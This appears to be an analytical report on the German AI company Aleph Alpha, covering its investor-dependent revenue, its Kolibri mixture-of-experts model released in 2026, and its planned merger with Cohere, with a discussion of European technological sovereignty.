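The group accounts do not show how much of the revenue came from the company's own shareholders. Revenue for 2024 and 2025 totalled €72.5 million, and investors had committed to orders worth €60 million. If they placed all of those orders in those two years, they accounted for more than four fifths of revenue, and research payments from Ipai may have raised that share further. The share would be much lower if the orders were spread over a longer period. Either way, the revenue is weaker evidence of demand than the same amount from customers with no stake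 in the company.

The start-up news site deutsche-startups.de reported a leadership shake-up at Aleph Alpha in July 2025 and the departure of Andrulis in October. In December it described the company as "still in crisis mode", and in January 2026 it reported layoffs. The layoffs were probably no surprise after a year in which the wage bill had grown much faster than sales.

### Kolibri

On 3 October 2026 Aleph Alpha presented Kolibri, a language model for public administration and industry. It works in German and English, and its Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use it commercially. The company had published the training code for its Pharia models but kept the commercial rights to them. It released Kolibri without the training code, according to *Aleph Alpha Kolibri* (Kumar, 2026).

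Kolibri has 78.1 billion parameters but uses only 3.46 billion for each token. It is a "mixture of experts" model. Each of its 50 layers contains 384 small sub-networks, called experts, and a router selects six of them for each token, in addition to one that every token passes through. Running the model therefore takes about as much computation as a model with 3.5 billion parameters. It still needs about 78 gigabytes of memory, as a large model would, because the router may select any expert. To make long documents less demanding to process, 40 of the layers use only the previous 512 tokens, while the other ten use the whole text.

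Aleph Alpha trained Kolibri on 768 Nvidia B200 chips in Germany and Finland, using nearly 24 trillion tokens, of which more than a fifth were German. For a mixture of experts, the rule of six operations applies to the parameters in use, so training took roughly

6 × 3.46 × 10^9 × 2.4 × 10^13 ≈ 5 × 10^23 operations.

That is a twentieth of the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. By the same rule, Luminous-supreme, which the company trained on about 588 billion tokens, took 2.5 × 10^23 operations. So Aleph Alpha used about twice the computation of its 2023 model to process some 40 times as much text. As Kumar points out, it also used other developers' models. It used Google's Gemma 4 and Mistral's NeMo to rephrase web text for the training data, and Alibaba's Qwen3 to label text for the quality filters.

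In the company's own tests, Kolibri outscored every model of similar size it was compared with, in both English and German. TestingCatalog's *Aleph Alpha releases open-weight Kolibri with 1M context* (2026), an article bylined to an AI agent, lists overall scores of 75.5 in English and 70.8 in German, and 96.9 on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American school students. The mathematics score deserves some caution because leading models had come close to full marks a year earlier, and the problems and their solutions were online well before Kolibri's knowledge cutoff of June 2026.

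Kolibri is still a long way from fulfilling Aleph Alpha's old promise to prevent hallucinations. The company trained the model to hold back when it lacks evidence, and on a test of factual knowledge Kolibri avoided a wrong answer on 44% of the questions. That is a big improvement on the 14.8% for an earlier version, Kolibri Origin. However, the test is harsher than the use the company described in 2023, in which the model would answer from documents that the customer had checked.

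Outsiders had published little on Kolibri's quality in its first weeks. The French trade publication LeMagIT judged in *Kolibri* (2026) that the model was not the best open-weight reasoning model, but saw advantages in its German, its compliance with European law and its efficiency when spread across several machines. Kumar, an IBM engineer, was more enthusiastic, but he has a friend on the Kolibri team and took nearly all his information from the developer's own documents.

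Kolibri also has a German competitor, Soofi S, which is another mixture of experts for German and English. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) presented the 30-billion-parameter model in July 2026. A German ministry would learn more from an independent comparison of the two than from either developer's own scores.

### Hype or a workable niche?

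In his article on Luminous, "the language model that wasn't", Dingemanse wrote that Aleph Alpha had profited from hype and from general nervousness about AI. He is largely right about the hype in 2023. The company described a mix of shares, grants and orders as money raised, and claimed parity with the world's best models when it had matched a three-year-old one. Ministers and journalists had little to check these claims against at the time, because the accounts and the Stanford results came later.

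The defence of Aleph Alpha is that it did a lot with little money. By the end of 2025 its shareholders had paid in a total of about €143 million, while Mistral announced a single funding round of €1.7 billion in September 2025. Aleph Alpha stopped chasing the largest models earlier than its publicity suggested, found customers who wanted AI on their own servers, and later trained a model that seems good for its size. On this view, the 2024 change of strategy was a correct response to the market, and the mistake was promising a German OpenAI in the first place.

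That is a reasonable defence of the engineering but a less convincing one of the business. The comparison with Mistral leaves out the research funding and the investors' orders, without which Aleph Alpha might have been a much smaller company. In 2025 it lost 82 cents for every euro of revenue, and its cash fell by €25 million to €68 million. Start-ups often lose money while they grow, and at that rate the cash would have lasted well over two years, so the company was not about to fail. But the niche had not yet paid for itself, and Aleph Alpha had already agreed to merge with Cohere by the time Kolibri came out.

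## What its course says about European technological sovereignty

If the merger closes, Cohere's shareholders will own about 90% of the combined company. Germany had promoted Aleph Alpha as a way to depend less on foreign AI, so this looks like a defeat for technological sovereignty. How serious it is depends on what "sovereign AI" means, and people use the phrase in at least four ways.

Suppose a German ministry uses a language model to draft replies to citizens' letters. Officials could call the model sovereign because Europeans own the supplier, because the model runs on computers in Europe, or because only European law applies, so no foreign government can order the supplier to hand over data or stop the service. They could also mean that the ministry can run the model itself and replace it when it wants to. A supplier may meet some of these conditions but not others. For example, an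 American company can own a data centre in Frankfurt, and a ministry can download a Chinese model and run it on its own computers.

### Who controlled Aleph Alpha

Jonas Andrulis lost his position in the company before Cohere became involved. He stepped down as chief executive in October 2025, and press reports agreed that he would not chair the advisory board, although that had been the original plan. Reto Spörri, a former Schwarz Group manager, and Ilhan Scheer, who had worked at the consultancy Accenture, replaced him and soon planned to cut about 50 jobs. Andrulis remained the largest shareholder, with 28%, according to heise online's *Schwarz Group secures more power at Aleph Alpha*.

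Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chains Lidl and Kaufland, held just under 14% of Aleph Alpha in mid-January 2026. It then moved to buy Bosch's stake of about 6%. Both companies had obtained veto rights on certain matters when they invested in 2023. Schwarz was also a customer, using Aleph Alpha's technology to draft and compare contracts. The purchase would give it about a fifth of the shares, too few to outvote the other shareholders combined. But because it had veto rights and one of its former managers held one of the two top jobs, it probably had more say than Andrulis, who owned a larger stake but no longer had a position at the company.

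Up to this point the company was no less European. A German retailer had taken over from a German founder as the dominant shareholder.

### The merger with Cohere

Cohere, founded in Toronto in 2019, sells language models to businesses and governments. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, co-wrote the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. On 24 April 2026, Cohere and Aleph Alpha announced in Berlin that they planned to merge. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, and Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, attended. Cohere's shareholders would receive about 90% of the combined company and Aleph Alpha's about 10%. The newspaper Handelsblatt put the combined company's value at roughly $20 billion, according to The Next Web's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha announce merger in Berlin*.

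"Acquisition" describes this deal more accurately than "merger", the companies' own term. The combined company will keep Cohere's name and chief executive. A person familiar with the deal said Cohere was buying Aleph Alpha, as Riehl (2026) reported in *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha to take on AI giants*. Cohere's finance chief, François Chadwick, told Reuters, "We are bringing Aleph Alpha into Cohere" (quoted in Tech.eu's *Aleph Alpha to be acquired by Cohere*, 2026).

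At $20 billion, the tenth going to Aleph Alpha's shareholders would be worth $2 billion. That figure depends on a steep rise in Cohere's own value. Investors had valued Cohere at $7 billion in September 2025, according to the consultancy blog Xpert.Digital. At that price, the same tenth would be worth

$7 billion ÷ 0.9 × 0.1 ≈ $0.78 billion.

The split also gives Aleph Alpha's owners only a tenth of the shares, though the company would bring roughly a sixth of the combined revenue. Aleph Alpha took in €41.5 million, or about $50 million, in 2025. Cohere's annual recurring revenue reached $240 million in 2026, according to *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026), a summary on the Chinese financial news site 中财网. Aleph Alpha's heavy losses, and the orders it received from its own investors, may explain the smaller share.

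Schwarz Group promised €500 million (about $600 million) for Cohere's next financing round. *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026), the companies' joint announcement published by Schwarz Digits, calls this "structured financing". Futurum Group's *Cohere Acquires Aleph Alpha* describes it as a mix of equity and research funding. Aleph Alpha's 2023 round had a similar mix, so the €500 million may not all be for shares. In late October, as Cohere was raising billions, the news agency dpa-AFX corrected the headline of *Schwarz-Gruppe investiert groß in KI-Start-up Cohere* (2026) because the amount each investor contributed to the round was not public.

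Even if all of Schwarz's $600 million buys shares at a $20 billion valuation, Schwarz will own only around 5% of the combined company. About 2% would come from its fifth of Aleph Alpha and 3% from the $600 million. Schwarz would have to rely more on contracts than on votes for its influence.

The talks took longer than some participants had hoped. In July the companies were still discussing how many employees Cohere would take on, who would lead, and what protective rights the German government would get, according to a Handelsblatt story summarised in Unternehmen-Heute's *Bericht*. The companies signed the definitive agreement on 16 September. Cohere announced that it would have headquarters in Berlin and Toronto and keep the Heidelberg office as a research centre. Scheer is to become chief operating officer, and Samuel Weinbach, Aleph Alpha's other founder, chief research officer.

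The German government's protective rights come from a one-euro federal stake in Cohere, which the finance ministry approved in November with extensive special rights attached, as Knauth (2026) reported in *Bund beteiligt sich mit einem Euro an KI-Firma Cohere*. According to the digital ministry, Cohere committed to protecting jobs, research and investment in Germany. The government is considering a larger stake. Canada's commitment may be much larger. *Cohere и Aleph Alpha договорились о слиянии* (ServerNews, 2026), a Russian trade-press article, mentions a possible $3 billion investment by a consortium with Canadian government backing.

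The deal still needed final regulatory approvals when the companies signed, and they expected to close it by the end of the year. As of early December 2026, neither had announced approval or completion.

### What the merger changes

| What "sovereign" can mean | Aleph Alpha in 2023 | After the planned merger |
|---|---|---|
| **European owners** | Strong. A German founder held a large stake, and Bosch, SAP and Schwarz Group invested | Weak. Cohere's existing shareholders would hold about 90%; the German state would have a one-euro stake with special rights |
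| **Computers in Europe** | Probably strong | Strong for European customers, if Cohere keeps its promise to use European infrastructure |
| **European law only** | Strong. It was a German company under German and EU law | Mixed. EU law would still cover its business in Europe, but a Canadian company would be in charge |
| **Customers can run and replace the model** | Mixed. Luminous was closed, and outsiders could not inspect it | Strong for Kolibri, which anyone can download; less certain for later models |

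The ownership score falls the most. Cohere is Canadian, but some of its owners are American. Its 2025 investors included the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD and Salesforce's venture arm.

Customers gained control during the same period, but Cohere contributed little to this. Aleph Alpha had already let customers choose among models in 2024, and it released Kolibri under a permissive licence while the merger was pending. Cohere's approach is at least compatible with customer control, since its Command models can also run on a customer's own machines.

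The location of the computers now depends heavily on STACKIT, Schwarz Group's cloud service, which is to provide the main technical infrastructure. Aleph Alpha's models already ran entirely on European infrastructure, according to ITPro's *Cohere's Aleph Alpha merger could create a transatlantic sovereign AI powerhouse*. Schwarz is building a German data centre with room for 100,000 AI chips. HumanXAI (2026), a commentary on the deal, calls this a real gain in sovereignty if STACKIT can grow enough. Some foreign dependence would remain, because Aleph Alpha trained Kolibri on Nvidia chips, and an American export ban could hurt even a European cloud with no American shareholders.

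Schwarz, the owner of Lidl, would also be the cloud provider, a leading investor and a customer. The joint announcement promised an alternative to dependence on "any single vendor", but a German authority that buys the whole package would depend less on American cloud companies and more on Schwarz.

Legal independence could become the most serious problem. The EU's planned Cloud and AI Development Act has four tiers of sovereignty for sensitive public work in areas such as health, finance and the courts. Stan (2026) pointed out in *PwC and Cohere form an enterprise AI alliance, launching first in Canada* that the highest tier requires EU ownership and control, staff who are EU nationals, and independence from the law of countries outside the EU. A company with mainly non-European shareholders would struggle to qualify for that tier. Germany's special rights might help the company argue that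 Europeans have some control, but they would not change who owns it.

The Dutch government has already acted on this concern. In May 2026 its investment-screening office blocked the American company Kyndryl from buying Solvinity, a cloud provider that runs the Netherlands' digital identity system. The German government, by contrast, supported the sale of Aleph Alpha to a Canadian buyer. The decisions are not strictly inconsistent, because the buyers come from different countries and Aleph Alpha does not run a national identity system, but they suggest that European governments lack a common view of when foreign ownership is acceptable.

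### An alliance, a sale or the wrong policy

Both governments present the deal as an alliance of middle powers, advanced economies that cannot match the United States or China in AI on their own. Wildberger predicted that "a global AI champion" would emerge. Solomon told the Financial Times that governments and companies should have a choice "between the hyperscalers [the largest cloud companies] and the hegemon". Scheer described the merged company as a counterweight for organisations that refuse to let a single provider or jurisdiction control their AI.

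Calling the deal an alliance is partly justified. Canada and Germany have a common interest in a supplier that neither Washington nor Beijing controls, and a combined company can spread research costs over more customers than either could alone. But the term suggests more equality than the deal provides. German shareholders get a small minority stake, and most of what Germany keeps is promises about offices, jobs and senior posts.

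Critics see the deal as the sale of a European champion. *Aleph Alpha & Cohere*, in the investor newsletter hightechinvesting, called it a quiet sale of Germany's AI hope and a bailout by Cohere. The German news agency dpa described it as a takeover in all but name. They are right that Cohere is buying Aleph Alpha, but "bailout" goes too far. Aleph Alpha had €68 million in the bank at the end of 2025, after its cash fell by €25 million that year. Its owners more likely sold because they doubted it could grow large enough alone than because it was running out of money.

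A third view is that Germany should have spent its effort on computing power, public purchasing or open models instead of trying to pick a champion. Few people have made this argument about Aleph Alpha specifically. Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, comes closest in his work on middle powers, which Goldman (2026) summarised in *Cohere's European push highlights the rise of AI's middle powers*. Leicht argued in January 2026 that such countries need a niche in the AI economy, access to computing power, and access to the best foreign defences against AI-powered threats. None of these requires a national rival to OpenAI.

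Goldman sees the merger as an attempt to deal with all three. The merger gives the companies a clearer niche, in AI for governments and regulated industries, and STACKIT could supply some of the computing power. There is little evidence on defence beyond Cohere's plan to acquire AISLE, which Cohere presents as a step towards "cyber-resilient sovereign AI".

### Would more money have helped?

Mistral is the obvious comparison, since it worked under the same EU law and started four years later.

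| | Aleph Alpha | Cohere | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Founded** | 2019 | 2019 | 2023 |
| **Capital** | About €143 million from shareholders by the end of 2025 | $600 million in August and September 2025 alone | €1.7 billion in September 2025; €3 billion in September 2026 |
| **Value** | About $2 billion, implied by the merger | $7 billion in September 2025; about $18 billion, implied by the merger | $14 billion in September 2025; €21 billion a year later |

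Mistral's latest round raised about 20 times what Aleph Alpha's shareholders had ever paid in. With that much money, Aleph Alpha could have trained much larger models and would have had less reason to sell. But these valuations reflect what investors expect and do not show that Mistral makes a profit.

It is harder to say why Mistral got the money. European investors were willing to back a model developer on a large scale. The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML led Mistral's 2025 funding round and agreed to use its AI in ASML's products and research, much as Schwarz was both an investor in Aleph Alpha and a customer. One difference is that Mistral built its strategy around open-weight models, which companies could download and test before paying, while Aleph Alpha kept Luminous closed. Years later, Aleph Alpha used one of Mistral's models to help build Kolibri.

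More money would not have made Aleph Alpha a German OpenAI. Cohere had several times as much and still struggled to keep pace with the American leaders, as Goldman notes. A few hundred million euros more, raised early, might have kept Aleph Alpha independent and put it in a position closer to Mistral's, but its record with Luminous makes it doubtful that it would have used the money well.

### Did public bodies buy enough?

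Aleph Alpha earned little from public bodies despite the praise it received from politicians. Its reported revenue in 2023 was below €1 million, although several public bodies were among its customers and partners. In July 2026 Handelsblatt reported that Cohere might be attracted by the prospect of winning the German state as an anchor customer (a large, reliable buyer), which suggests that the state had not been one for Aleph Alpha.

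Meanwhile, France and Germany planned to sign a binding framework agreement with Aleph Alpha's competitor Mistral and the German software company SAP by mid-2026, according to BMDS, Germany's digital ministry. The partnership is open to other European providers of sovereign technology, so the partners may have to decide whether a company based in Toronto and Berlin qualifies.

Larger public contracts could have helped Aleph Alpha substantially, because its 2025 loss of €34 million was very large for the company but tiny relative to the federal budget. But a ministry that buys a product to keep the supplier in business is subsidizing it, and its staff may end up with a worse tool. A better policy would have been to buy more AI from several suppliers and require contracts to let ministries move their data and switch models. Aleph Alpha might have won a good share of those contracts after it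 changed its strategy in 2024.

### Did lighter rules help?

The relief Aleph Alpha gained in the AI Act came too late to affect its main decisions. The company gave up competing on the largest models in 2024, a year before any duties on model providers applied, so compliance costs cannot have directly caused the change. The prospect of regulation could have discouraged investors earlier, but it did not stop them from putting billions into Mistral.

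If Parliament's stricter draft had required Aleph Alpha to hire ten extra specialists at €100,000 a year each, the annual cost would have been €1 million. That is more than the company's reported revenue for 2023, so Andrulis had good reason to worry when he spoke to the Bundestag. By 2025 the same amount would have been only about 3% of the company's staff costs, and it had much larger problems.

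The exemption from the duties for systemic-risk models may be temporary. The two companies want to develop "next-generation frontier models" together. If they succeed, those models may exceed the compute threshold that all of Aleph Alpha's known models stayed below, and the merged company would then have all the duties that Germany tried to remove in 2023.

### Does ownership matter if customers control the model?

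A ministry that has downloaded Kolibri can keep using it whatever happens to the company. The model's Apache licence is irrevocable, so neither Cohere nor a later owner can withdraw the right to use that version. The shareholders' nationality therefore matters much less to the ministry than if it had to send every request to the supplier's servers.

This argument also weakens the case for a national champion. If running the model on its own machines protects the ministry, it could do the same with an open-weight model from Mistral, Meta or Alibaba. Goldman notes that some users distrust Chinese models because their answers on history and politics may follow the Chinese government's views. Models also vary in the quality of their German. These concerns are stronger reasons to test models carefully, and perhaps to pay for a good open German one, than to protect a particular company.

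Ownership still matters for Kolibri's successors. Language models become outdated quickly, and the owners will decide whether to publish the next one, how much to spend on German, and whether a small public customer gets help when something breaks. The commitments the digital ministry described cover jobs, research and investment in Germany. A promise to keep releasing models that customers can run without Cohere would help the ministry in the example more, and would still be useful if Cohere were sold.
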